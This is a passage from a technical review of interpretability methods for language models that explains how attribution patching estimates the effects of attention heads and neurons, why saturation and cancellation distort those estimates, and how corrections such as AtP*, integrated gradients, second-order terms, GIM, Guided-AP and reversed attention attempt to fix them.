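A linear approximation works best for small changes, and one head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream. Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs and for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

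Nanda's explanation involves layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before a layer uses it. The rescaling undoes any stretching of the whole vector, so the gradient can be badly misleading when a patch overwrites the entire vector. But a head's contribution is usually nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, and for small changes in that direction the rescaling is almost the same as multiplying by a constant. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradient estimates to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, which is convenient because there are more heads and neurons to test.

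Because the estimate is linear and the heads in one layer write to the residual stream in parallel, their estimates sum to the estimate for the whole layer. A head's estimate also splits exactly into one part per token position, which shows where in the sentence the head matters. But adding estimates across layers would count some effects twice, since the gradient for a head in layer 7 already includes its output's effect through layer 8.

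Nanda expects the estimates to be most accurate near the end of the model, where few non-linear steps remain before the logits. Zhang and Wang's findings support this reasoning. They traced most of the error to non-linear steps in the layers after the patched component, and found that the component's own curvature predicted the error poorly.

A linear estimate also ignores interactions, as when a later component needs signals from two heads at once. Nanda replies that patching one head at a time fails in the same case, and argues more generally that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching does too. That is a fair defence for such interactions, but not for saturation or cancellation, where patching measures a large effect and the gradient estimate can be close to zero.

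### Saturation

A function is saturated where its curve is nearly flat. Attention weights saturate because of the softmax. Take one token's raw attention score $s$, and let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores. If only $s$ varies, the token's attention weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+R} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = s - \ln R$$

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1.

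Suppose $x$ is 6 on the clean prompt and a patch lowers it to 0. The attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, a change of about −0.498. The slope of the sigmoid is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.00247 at $x = 6$. The gradient estimate is therefore −6 × 0.00247, or about −0.015, roughly 34 times too small.

If the logit difference rises by 3 for every unit of this attention weight, the patch lowers the logit difference by 1.49, but the estimated drop is only 0.044. A minor head with an accurately estimated effect of −0.1 would rank above this one.

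Denoising moves in the opposite direction, so $x$ starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and rises to 6. The estimate is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, about three times the true change of 0.498. An increase of 1.5 is impossible, because an attention weight that starts at 0.5 can't rise by more than 0.5. The same two activations can therefore produce a severe underestimate or a moderate overestimate, depending on which prompt supplies the gradient.

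Kramár and colleagues found many severe underestimates in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, especially when they patched queries and keys. Many of these patches changed attention substantially, as the saturation account predicts. When researchers patch a head's whole output, that head's softmax has already been computed, so the saturated weight belongs to a later head that reads the output. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, whose average weight of 0.59 on the right name is far from saturated. If that weight were 0.99 on some prompt, a gradient taken there could make the S-inhibition heads look nearly irrelevant to the name movers' attention.

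Saturation also occurs outside attention. Nanda gives the log-probability of a token the model is already confident about as another example, and neurons can have flat regions too.

### Cancellation

A head can affect the answer by several routes, some of which raise the metric while others lower it. The gradient sums their effects. If the total is small compared with the individual effects, a modest error in one of them can cancel most of the total.

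Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 3.0 through its direct contribution to the logits and raises it by 2.5 through later heads' response to the change. The true effect is −0.5. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct part but overestimates the later heads' response by 18%, at 2.95, the estimated total is −0.05, a tenth of the true effect. If it underestimates the response by 18%, at 2.05, the total is −0.95, almost twice the true effect. Errors of the same size can therefore shrink a head's estimated effect by a much larger factor than they can inflate it.

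Such cancellation is plausible in real models, since backup heads compensate for losses elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues looked for evidence of it by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, but it was 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the most severely underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. A third badly underestimated neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

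The approximation may also be useful for finding backup heads. Nanda notes that their response to a missing name mover is strongly non-linear and can cancel out over a full patch, so actual patching may show no effect. A gradient estimate uses only the slope at one end of the patch, so it can still give these heads a large score. That score would be wrong about the patch's effect, but it would help identify heads involved in the task.

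### Screening first and patching afterwards

To deal with these errors, researchers usually sort the heads by the absolute value of their gradient estimates, patch the top ones, and rank those by the measured effects. Kramár and colleagues call the patching step verification.

When patching is used to verify the estimates, overestimates do little harm. A head that wrongly looks important leads to one unnecessary patch per prompt pair, and the measured effect then moves it down the list. An underestimated head may never be patched, which would leave the error uncorrected. This is why both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues worry more about false negatives, which are important heads that look unimportant, than about false positives.

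In Zhang and Wang's example from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th by activation patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone who used attribution patching to choose which heads to patch would have had to patch at least the top 27 to find it.

The number of heads that must be patched to find the important ones therefore matters more than the precision of the gradient scores. If the lowest-ranked of the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-70B were at position 300 in the gradient ranking, confirming all five would take 300 patches per prompt pair, compared with 5,120 for the full set of heads. If it were at position 4,000, screening with gradients would save little.

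But the researcher doesn't know these positions in advance and has to decide when to stop. Kramár and colleagues suggest testing random groups of components from outside the top of the list, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the screen missed.

Attribution patching also found the important components with less total work than the other methods tested for choosing which components to patch first, such as patching components in blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on matched sentences. These tests covered models of up to 12 billion parameters and a small set of prompts.

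Syed and colleagues found further evidence that the two steps work well together. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, they used gradient scores to discard most of the connections in a small model and then ran a patching-based search on the rest. The combination was better than gradient scores alone at recovering the connections that human researchers had identified.

Screening is less useful for a small model. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, and patching them all is easy when the prompts are short. The case for screening is stronger for large models and for finer questions, such as which head matters at which token position and whether it matters through its query, key or value. It also depends on verifying the estimates. If someone deletes heads or publishes a list based on the estimates alone, false positives matter too.

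### Averaging over prompts

Scores normally come from many prompts, and the ranking can change depending on whether one takes the absolute value of the estimates before or after averaging them. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value for each text first, a choice they describe as crucial, because otherwise large positive and negative contributions would cancel. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues do the same for attribution patching.

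Suppose a head's true effects on two prompts are 1.0 and −0.6, which average to 0.2. If the gradient estimates are 0.8 and −0.8, their signed average is zero and the head drops out of the ranking. Averaging the absolute estimates instead gives 0.8, so the head stays near the top and gets verified. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancelled this way across their indirect object identification sentences.

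Averaging absolute values also helps with cancellation between routes inside the model. Kramár and colleagues observed that this failure tends to depend on the prompt pair. A head whose routes cancel almost perfectly on one pair may get a reasonable estimate on the next, and an average of absolute values preserves that evidence. Averaging probably helps less with saturation, because if an attention weight is close to 1 on every clean prompt, the gradient will be tiny on all of them.

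The drawback of averaging absolute values is that a head with effects of 0.8 and −0.8 on two prompts gets a high score even though its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so by their definition this head is a false positive, and verification will remove it. A researcher who wants to know which heads matter on individual prompts might prefer to keep it. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, but researchers can store the signed estimates alongside the ranking without further passes through the model.

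## Corrections to gradient estimates

Patching only the top heads in a gradient ranking identifies overestimates among them, but misses heads that ranked too low because their effects were underestimated. Most proposed corrections therefore change the estimates themselves, for example by calculating one step exactly or adding a term for curvature. Some corrections estimate the effect of patching one head while the rest of the model responds normally. Others produce a number that includes the effects of other heads, so the corrected ranking can differ from a patching ranking even when the correction works as intended.

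### Recomputing the softmax exactly

AtP*, the improved version of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, has two parts. The query-key fix deals with saturation. When a patch changes a head's query or key, the next step in the model is the softmax, which is where the linear approximation can be badly wrong. The fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them:

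$$\hat{\Delta}^{QK} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_w M$$

Here $w$ is the vector of attention weights and the gradient comes from the clean run. In the earlier sigmoid example, plain attribution patching estimated a drop of 0.044 in the logit difference. The fix computes the true change in the attention weight, −0.498, and multiplies it by the gradient, 3, which gives the correct drop of 1.49.

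Recomputing the weights for queries is easy, because a single calculation can combine all the corrupted queries with the clean keys. Keys are harder, since each key affects the weights at every later position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the obvious method takes on the order of $T^3$ operations, but Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in $T^2$. A shortcut exists because a new key changes only one raw score in each row. If that score rises by $c$ and its old weight was $w$, the new weight is

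$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{c}}{1 - w + w\,e^{c}}$$

and all the other weights in the row change by the same factor, $(1-w')/(1-w)$.

Kramár and colleagues tested the query-key fix on Pythia-12B with a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country. They scored each head's query, key, value and output separately at each token, and the fix removed most of the severe underestimates. It changes only the estimates for queries and keys. Ranking heads by their whole outputs gives the same list with or without the fix, because the gradient still passes through the softmaxes of later heads in the usual way.

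### Dropping one layer from the gradient

The other part of AtP*, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between a head's direct effect and its effects through later layers. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as in attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer, set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, and compute the estimate for every head.
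3. Repeat this for each of the model's $L$ layers.
4. For each head, add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L-1$.

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping a head's own layer always gives an estimate of zero for that head.

GradDrop reduces the error in the earlier example of cancellation. The direct effect of −3.0 and the indirect effect of 2.5 gave a true total of −0.5, but the gradient method estimated the indirect effect as 2.95, which shrank the total to −0.05. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of −3.0, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives −0.05. The GradDrop score is (3.0 + 10 × 0.05) / 11, or about 0.32, which is much closer than 0.05 to the true magnitude of 0.5.

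But if the gradient estimate of the indirect part is 2.05, the plain estimate is −0.95 and GradDrop raises its size to (3.0 + 10 × 0.95) / 11, or 1.14. GradDrop makes underestimates less likely but overestimates larger. This is worthwhile when researchers patch the top heads afterwards, but the score is a poor measure of an effect's size and doesn't show its sign.

GradDrop needs up to $L$ extra backward passes, and averaging over many prompts removes much of its advantage. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both parts of AtP*, GradDrop and the query-key fix, for a single prompt pair, but only the query-key fix for attention components over many prompts.

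### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end of a patch with an average along the way. For a single head, move its output in a straight line from the clean value $a$ to the corrupted value $a+\delta$, take the gradient at $S$ points $t_1,\dots,t_S$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the average by $\delta$:

$$\hat{\Delta}^{IG} = \delta\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_a M(a + t_s\,\delta)$$

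As $S$ grows, the sum approaches the integral of the metric's rate of change along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, the patching effect. The method therefore removes errors from both saturation and cancellation, with no need to distinguish them. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points (5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6) gives a change of −0.498, correct to three decimal places.

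This form takes $S$ forward and backward passes per head to approximate a number that one real patch gives exactly in a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang use it as a ceiling for the accuracy of other estimates, which seems to be its proper role. Patching the heads would make more sense for ranking them.

The other form moves all the components from clean to corrupted together. It takes $S$ passes in total, regardless of the number of heads. But as Zhang and Wang point out, the result is no longer the effect of one head on its own, because each gradient depends on how far the other heads have moved.

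A toy metric with two heads shows the difference. Let $u$ and $v$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If both heads are needed for the answer, the metric is $uv$, and patching either head alone lowers it from 1 to 0. If either head is enough, the metric is $u+v-uv$, and patching one head alone leaves it at 1.

| Metric | Effect of patching one head | Plain gradient estimate | Joint integrated gradients |
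|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Either head enough | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In both cases the joint form divides the effect of patching the two heads together, −1, equally between them. It estimates the effect of single-head patching less accurately than the plain gradient does. In the second case it might still be the more useful score, because it gives credit to a head whose backup would compensate if that head alone were patched.

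### Adding a term for curvature

Zhang and Wang's second-order correction keeps the gradient at the clean end of the patch and adds information about how that gradient is changing. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the numbers in the head's output. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi$$

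The attribution patching estimate $\hat{\Delta}$ is $\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ plus the remainder $\Phi$. The correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate, which leaves only $\Phi$ as error. If the Hessian $H$ changes along the path at a rate of at most $L_3$, then $|\Phi|$ is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$.

For a head that outputs 128 numbers at one token, $H$ has 128 × 128 entries, but the program doesn't need to build it. The program computes the gradient in a differentiable form, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the resulting number. This gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, whose dot product with $\delta$ gives the term needed.

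The correction works well for small changes, but the change in the sigmoid example is large. The second derivative of the curve at $x = 6$ is −0.00245, so the correction is ½ × 36 × (−0.00245), or −0.044. This moves the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, but the true change is −0.498. The slope and curvature at the flat end of the curve contain very little information about its steep middle.

Zhang and Wang's answer is to split the patch into $K$ equal steps of size $\eta = \delta/K$ and apply the correction at the start of each one, with the gradient and the Hessian taken at that point:

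$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\Big(\eta\cdot\nabla_a M(a+j\eta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H(a+j\eta)\,\eta\Big)$$

Each step is $K$ times shorter than the whole patch, so the bound on its remainder is $K^3$ times smaller. There are $K$ steps, so the bound on the total error falls as $1/K^2$. In the sigmoid example, two steps give −0.338 and five steps give −0.488, which is within 2% of the true value. On one of Zhang and Wang's 14 combinations of model and task, a single step more than doubled the error, while five steps gave a smaller error than plain attribution patching.

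They also turn the correction into a warning about which estimates to distrust. The reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score far below 1 suggests that attribution patching is accurate, and a score near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, the underestimated head mentioned earlier, had a score of 1.32. The correction raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still well below the true effect of 0.765, and moved the head from 27th place to 12th.

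In the sigmoid example the score is about 3, which is a clear warning, even though the actual error is about 33 times the estimate. For denoising on the same curve, the score gives no warning. The patch starts at $x = 0$, where the sigmoid's second derivative is exactly zero, so the score is zero and one step of correction changes nothing, yet the gradient estimate is three times too large. Five steps would again come within about 2%. Because this error is an overestimate, patching the top heads would reveal it.

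Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The score did better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes. It seems useful for choosing which estimates to check, but much less useful for measuring how wrong they are.

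### One head or all heads together

The derivation above treats one head at a time, and so does the guarantee that Zhang and Wang prove for their workflow. But an appendix on implementation describes a different calculation. The program computes the Hessian-vector product for all components at once and then reads off each component's share. If $\delta$ now stands for the changes in all the heads together, head $i$ receives

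$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i\cdot(H\delta)_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the $H_{ii}$ term is part of the single-head effect. The other terms come from interactions with other heads, which do not change when a researcher patches head $i$ alone.

These extra terms can make estimates worse, as they do for the toy metric $uv$. The plain gradient correctly gives each head an effect of −1, and the single-head correction is zero because the metric is linear in each head separately. The joint correction adds 0.5 to each estimate, changing it to −0.5. This matches joint integrated gradients, as it always does when the metric has no terms above second order.

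A head's interactions with other heads may be much larger than its own curvature. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared the two in Qwen3-8B on indirect object identification, combining the interactions as the square root of the sum of their squares. The median ratio of interactions to curvature was 5.8 when they considered 32 heads and 77.2 when they considered all 1,152. The joint correction adds the interactions with their signs, so many may cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

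Computing the correction separately for each head would avoid this problem but remove most of the reason for using it, because each head would need its own Hessian-vector product, which is slower than a real patch. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a single product took about as long as 15 batched patches.

A compromise is to flip the sign of each head's change at random before computing the joint product, then average over many repetitions. A head's own curvature term contains its change twice, so the flips don't affect it, while the interaction terms vary in sign and average to zero. With a ratio of 77, however, it would take about 77², or 6,000, products to shrink the noise to the size of the term itself, which is more than five times the number of heads.

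This leaves some doubt about Zhang and Wang's results. They measured accuracy against single-head patching, so the improvements they report are valid whichever version they ran. But their proof covers the single-head version, and only the joint version needs as little compute as they describe. If the accuracy came from one version and the compute savings from the other, no single procedure would have both. They state that they computed each effect in isolation in their separate tests on connections between components.

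### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIM* that patching itself can also underestimate importance, so the problem is more than approximation error. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens whose values carry the same information. If an intervention lowers the raw score of one token, the softmax shifts weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. *GIM* calls this attention self-repair.

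The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the raw attention score of token $j$, $w_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = w_j\left(g_j - \sum_k w_k\,g_k\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between token $j$'s contribution to the output and the weighted average contribution of all the tokens. If every token with substantial weight contributes equally, this difference is close to zero for each of them, however important they are as a group.

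GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes the backward pass in three places and leaves the forward pass unchanged. At the softmax, it divides the raw scores by a temperature above 1 and recomputes the attention weights, which makes them more even. For example, with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and $g$ equal to 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient for either of the first two tokens is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become roughly 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the gradient rises to about 0.031, ignoring a constant factor. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results on one model and two datasets.

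GIM treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, because the rescaling would otherwise make up for part of a lost signal. Where the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values or queries and keys, GIM halves the gradient. For the toy metric $uv$, the ordinary gradient gives each factor the full effect of −1, which adds up to −2, although removing both lowers the metric by only 1. Halving the gradient gives each factor −0.5.

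This is again the joint effect rather than the effect of a single head. In the example with three tokens, removing the score of one important token changes the head's output by only about 0.01, so the small ordinary gradient was accurate. GIM is designed to score such a token higher. This probably helps explain why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on most tasks when they judged both methods against single-head patching.

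Edin and colleagues used a different standard, removing components cumulatively from the top and from the bottom of the ranking and measuring how much the output changed. They report that GIM did better than the gradient methods they compared it with. They also found direct evidence of self-repair. In Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset, removing a head's two largest attention scores together often had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. They estimated these effects inside the attention layer, which excludes any response from later layers, and looked only at cases where several tokens contributed substantially.

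Their criticism of AtP* is less convincing. They write that its softmax rule ignores the normalisation of the weights, but Kramár and colleagues' formula uses all the recomputed weights, which still sum to one. AtP* does give a low score to a key with a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt, as it should, because it is meant to predict the effect of patching that key alone.

Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method from Jafari and colleagues, changes the backward pass more thoroughly. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a change in activation by a number from the backward pass. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, RelP replaces the gradient with propagation coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older family of methods starts with the output and divides responsibility for it among the inputs at each layer, using a separate rule for each kind of operation. One earlier version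 for transformers, for example, treated the attention matrix and the normalisation factor as constants. RelP's coefficients need not equal the local slope, so a flat region doesn't necessarily produce a small score. But the scores depend on the chosen rules, which don't by themselves ensure that a head's score equals its patching effect.

### Learning the errors from real patches

The newest method, Guided-AP, was published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026. It patches a small number of components, compares their true effects with the gradient estimates, and uses the differences to correct the estimates for components it hasn't patched. It doesn't explain why the estimates are wrong.

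For a single prompt, it assumes that many errors point the same way. With a budget of 256 real patches for one layer, the procedure is:

1. Sort the components by the size of their gradient estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 components, eight from each group, and record each error (the true effect minus the estimate).
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.
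4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates and replace those with the measured effects.

The main alternative is to use the whole compute budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than this alternative's at the same running time, and it also did better in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The sample has to be representative, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

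All of these single-prompt tests used neurons, so it is not known whether attention heads share an error in the same way. The benefit for a ranking is also doubtful, because adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their signed order, although it can change their order by absolute value. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

The test also included the second-order correction and single-component integrated gradients, each applied to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. On indirect object identification, the uncorrected error was 1.47% of the total effect. The five-step second-order correction and integrated gradients both reduced this to 1.31%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95%. The agreement between the two derivative methods suggests that they corrected nearly all the error they could in those 256 neurons, and that most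 of the remaining error came from the thousands of neurons left uncorrected.

When there are many prompts for the same task, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues did test this version on attention heads. They learned the corrections from 50 prompts by patching the heads with the largest estimates on each, for a total of 1,600 patches per model and task. Then they added each head's average observed error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. The correction improves a head's average estimate only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

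On factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 79% in one model and 75% in the other, even though the patches used to learn it covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the average of the measured effects as the estimate gave an error at least 5.8 times as large in every setting. The error in a head's gradient estimate therefore seems to vary less from prompt to prompt than the head's effect does.

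On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, since they patched a head only on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may not be typical. On subject-verb agreement, they could not establish a benefit. They also found no clear improvement in identifying the ten most important heads on any of the tasks. The best results so far are for the size of the average effects, which may matter less than their order to someone who wants a ranking.

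Guided-AP can also use the learned errors to decide which heads to patch on new prompts. This requires the expected size of a head's error, regardless of sign. If a head is overestimated on half the prompts and underestimated on the rest, its average error is near zero. A fixed correction won't improve its estimates, but the head is a good candidate for patching.

### Where the error comes from

AtP* and GIM attribute much of the error to the softmax next to the component under study. But Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that a correction based only on the component's surroundings can't work.

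Their main evidence concerns neurons. They patched the input to a neuron's activation function and compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the whole network's response. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

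This is strong evidence against that repair, but neither AtP* nor GIM uses it. The query-key fix doesn't rely on local curvature, because it recomputes the softmax exactly. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP* removed about a third of the median error for attention heads and 4% for neurons, while the second-order correction removed most of the error for both. However, they had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing components whose activation region changes. The original step drops one layer at a time, so the comparison may not be fair to AtP*.

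The accounts also conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different patches. The saturation errors that Kramár and colleagues found came mostly from patching queries and keys. Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, so any error in their estimates must arise downstream, though some of it may come from saturated softmaxes in later heads.

Results from GPT-2 small give the downstream account some further support. The estimated rate at which the Hessian changes along a patch fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if the error builds up over the layers after the patch. Gemma-2-2B showed no such steady decline. Neither result shows how much of the error comes from later softmaxes rather than other non-linear steps such as neurons and normalisation. One could test this by recomputing the later attention weights exactly after patching a head's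 output, keeping the linear approximation for everything else, and measuring how much of the error disappears.

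## The case for reversed attention

Researchers can use reversed attention to rank heads with ordinary prompts, each paired with a target token. Katz and Wolf proposed the method in December 2024 and published the paper in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The method builds on *Backward Lens* (2024), by Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, which translated gradients into words from the model's vocabulary to study how training stores new information.

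Katz and Wolf argue that the reversed attention matrix shows where training would redirect a head's attention, and that heads with large matrices are the ones that matter for the prediction.

### Deriving the matrix

A head's output is $AVW_O$. Let $\Delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output, with one row per token position. The layer sums the outputs of its heads, so every head receives the same $\Delta$.

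Multiplying $\Delta$ by $W_O^\top$ carries this error signal back through the output projection. Multiplying the result by the values gives one number for every pair of positions:

$$E = \Delta W_O^\top V^\top$$

The entry $E_{ij}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention weight $A_{ij}$. If it is negative, more attention from position $i$ to position $j$ would lower the loss.

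The next step back is through the softmax, whose derivative GIM also uses in modified form. It subtracts the row's attention-weighted average, $m_i$, because a position can give more attention to one token only by taking it from others:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(E_{ij} - m_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad m_i = \sum_k A_{ik}E_{ik}$$

Each entry of the reversed attention matrix $R$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to one entry of $QK^\top$, the product of queries and keys. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) independently derived the same softmax derivative in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, while studying how training shapes attention.

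$R$ is lower triangular because $A_{ij}$ is zero for every token that comes after position $i$. Each row also sums to zero:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(E_{ij} - m_i) = m_i - m_i\sum_j A_{ij} = 0$$

This makes sense because adding the same number to every raw score in a row doesn't change the softmax. It also means the first row is always zero, since the first token can attend only to itself.

The backward pass uses $R$ in much the same way as the forward pass uses $A$. $R$ multiplies the keys to give the gradients of the queries, and its transpose multiplies the queries to give the gradients of the keys:

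$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q} = RK, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial K} = R^\top Q$$

Katz and Wolf leave rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, out of the derivation. Many current models use these embeddings, as do two of the models that Katz and Wolf tested, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. The formula for $R$ stays the same in such models, but the two products give the gradients of the rotated queries and keys.

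### What the signs mean

Suppose a position attends to three tokens with weights $A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and that $E = (-1, 2, 0)$. More attention to the first token would lower the loss, and more attention to the second would raise it. The weighted average is −0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.3. Subtracting it from $E$ leaves (−0.7, 2.3, 0.3), and multiplying by the weights gives

$$R = (-0.49,\ 0.46,\ 0.03)$$

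before scaling. The entries sum to zero, and the norm of the row is 0.67. The third entry is positive even though $E$ is zero for that token, because attention there does less to lower the loss than the row's attention does on average.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative entry raises the raw score. Subtracting this row from the raw scores changes the weights from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.84, 0.09, 0.07), shifting attention to the first token from the other two.

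The same holds for the queries and keys. Training changes the matrix $W_Q$, and therefore changes the queries only indirectly. If $x_i$ is the head's input at position $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, an update based on that position alone shifts its query by

$$-\eta\,\|x_i\|^2 \sum_j R_{ij}k_j$$

The query therefore moves towards the keys with negative entries and away from the keys with positive ones.

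Katz and Wolf write in one passage that positive entries pull queries and keys together, but in a figure caption they write that negative entries do. The caption is right. Agarwal and colleagues also state that scores fall where the gradient is positive and rise where it is negative.

### Cherry tomatoes, Italy and France

To rank heads, Katz and Wolf compute the norm of $R$ for each head on each example, average each head's norms and sort the heads from largest to smallest average. They use 25 examples per task. Like absolute values in attribution patching, norms can't cancel across prompts, but they discard the sign of a head's effect.

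The matrices themselves provide some of the evidence for reversed attention. Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato" as the target. Only a few heads had a large reversed attention norm, while many had a large forward attention norm, and the two norms showed no apparent correlation.

In the head with the second-largest norm (layer 11, head 2), the forward attention went mostly to the newline at the start of the prompt, which reveals little about the answer. The reversed attention was concentrated in the row for "of" and the column for "tomato", so gradient descent would make "of" attend more to "tomato" and less to the newline. When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry", the head still had one of the largest norms, but the main entry moved to the column for "Cherry".

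The head's location explains some of this tidiness. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so layer 11 is the last if Katz and Wolf number them from zero. The loss depends only on the prediction after "of", and no later attention layer can bring information from earlier positions to that one. Every row of $R$ except the last must then be zero in this layer, whatever the head does. The concentration on one column is better evidence because the head's location doesn't force it.

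The other example is "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", which GPT-2 XL completed with "Florence". Katz and Wolf used "Florence" as the target and looked at the head with the largest norm out of 1,200. Its reversed attention would strengthen attention to "Italy" and weaken attention to "France". They also examined another of the top heads, head 8 in layer 30. Its forward attention gives fairly high weight to both countries. Gradient descent would strengthen its attention to "France" if the target were "Paris", and to "Italy" if the target were "Rome". The forward attention is the same for both targets because the target doesn't affect the forward pass.

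The top head in OPT-350m, a smaller open model with 384 heads, showed the same pattern for "Paris". Katz and Wolf caution that the matrices show how gradient descent would repurpose a head, but not necessarily what the head does now.

An activation patching score gives one number for a head, while $R$ also shows which pair of tokens is involved. The method needs no corrupted prompt, so the ranking doesn't depend on which words a researcher chooses to alter. It takes only a forward and a backward pass per example, and it was competitive with causal mediation in the unmasking test.

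### Where it fits among gradient methods

Reversed attention measures how sensitive the loss is to a head's attention scores, while attribution patching also takes into account how much a patch would change the activation, by multiplying the gradient by that change. Suppose the loss changes by 0.5 per unit change in one head's score and by 0.1 per unit change in another's. Reversed attention ranks the first head higher. If switching to a corrupted prompt would change the first score by 0.1 and the second by 3, the estimated effects are 0.05 and 0.3, so multiplying by the change ranks the second head higher.

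The attribution patching estimate for the head's attention scores would be the sum of each entry of $R$ times the change in the corresponding entry of $QK^\top$. But computing that change would require a second prompt, and much of the appeal of reversed attention is that it needs only one.

Reversed attention also has a close but awkward relationship with Michel and colleagues' mask score, which multiplies a head's output by its gradient. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score of this kind for models trained on tables. Let $a_i$ be the head's output at position $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the gradient there. The output is a weighted sum of values passed through $W_O$, so

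$$a_i\cdot\Delta_i = \sum_j A_{ij}E_{ij} = m_i$$

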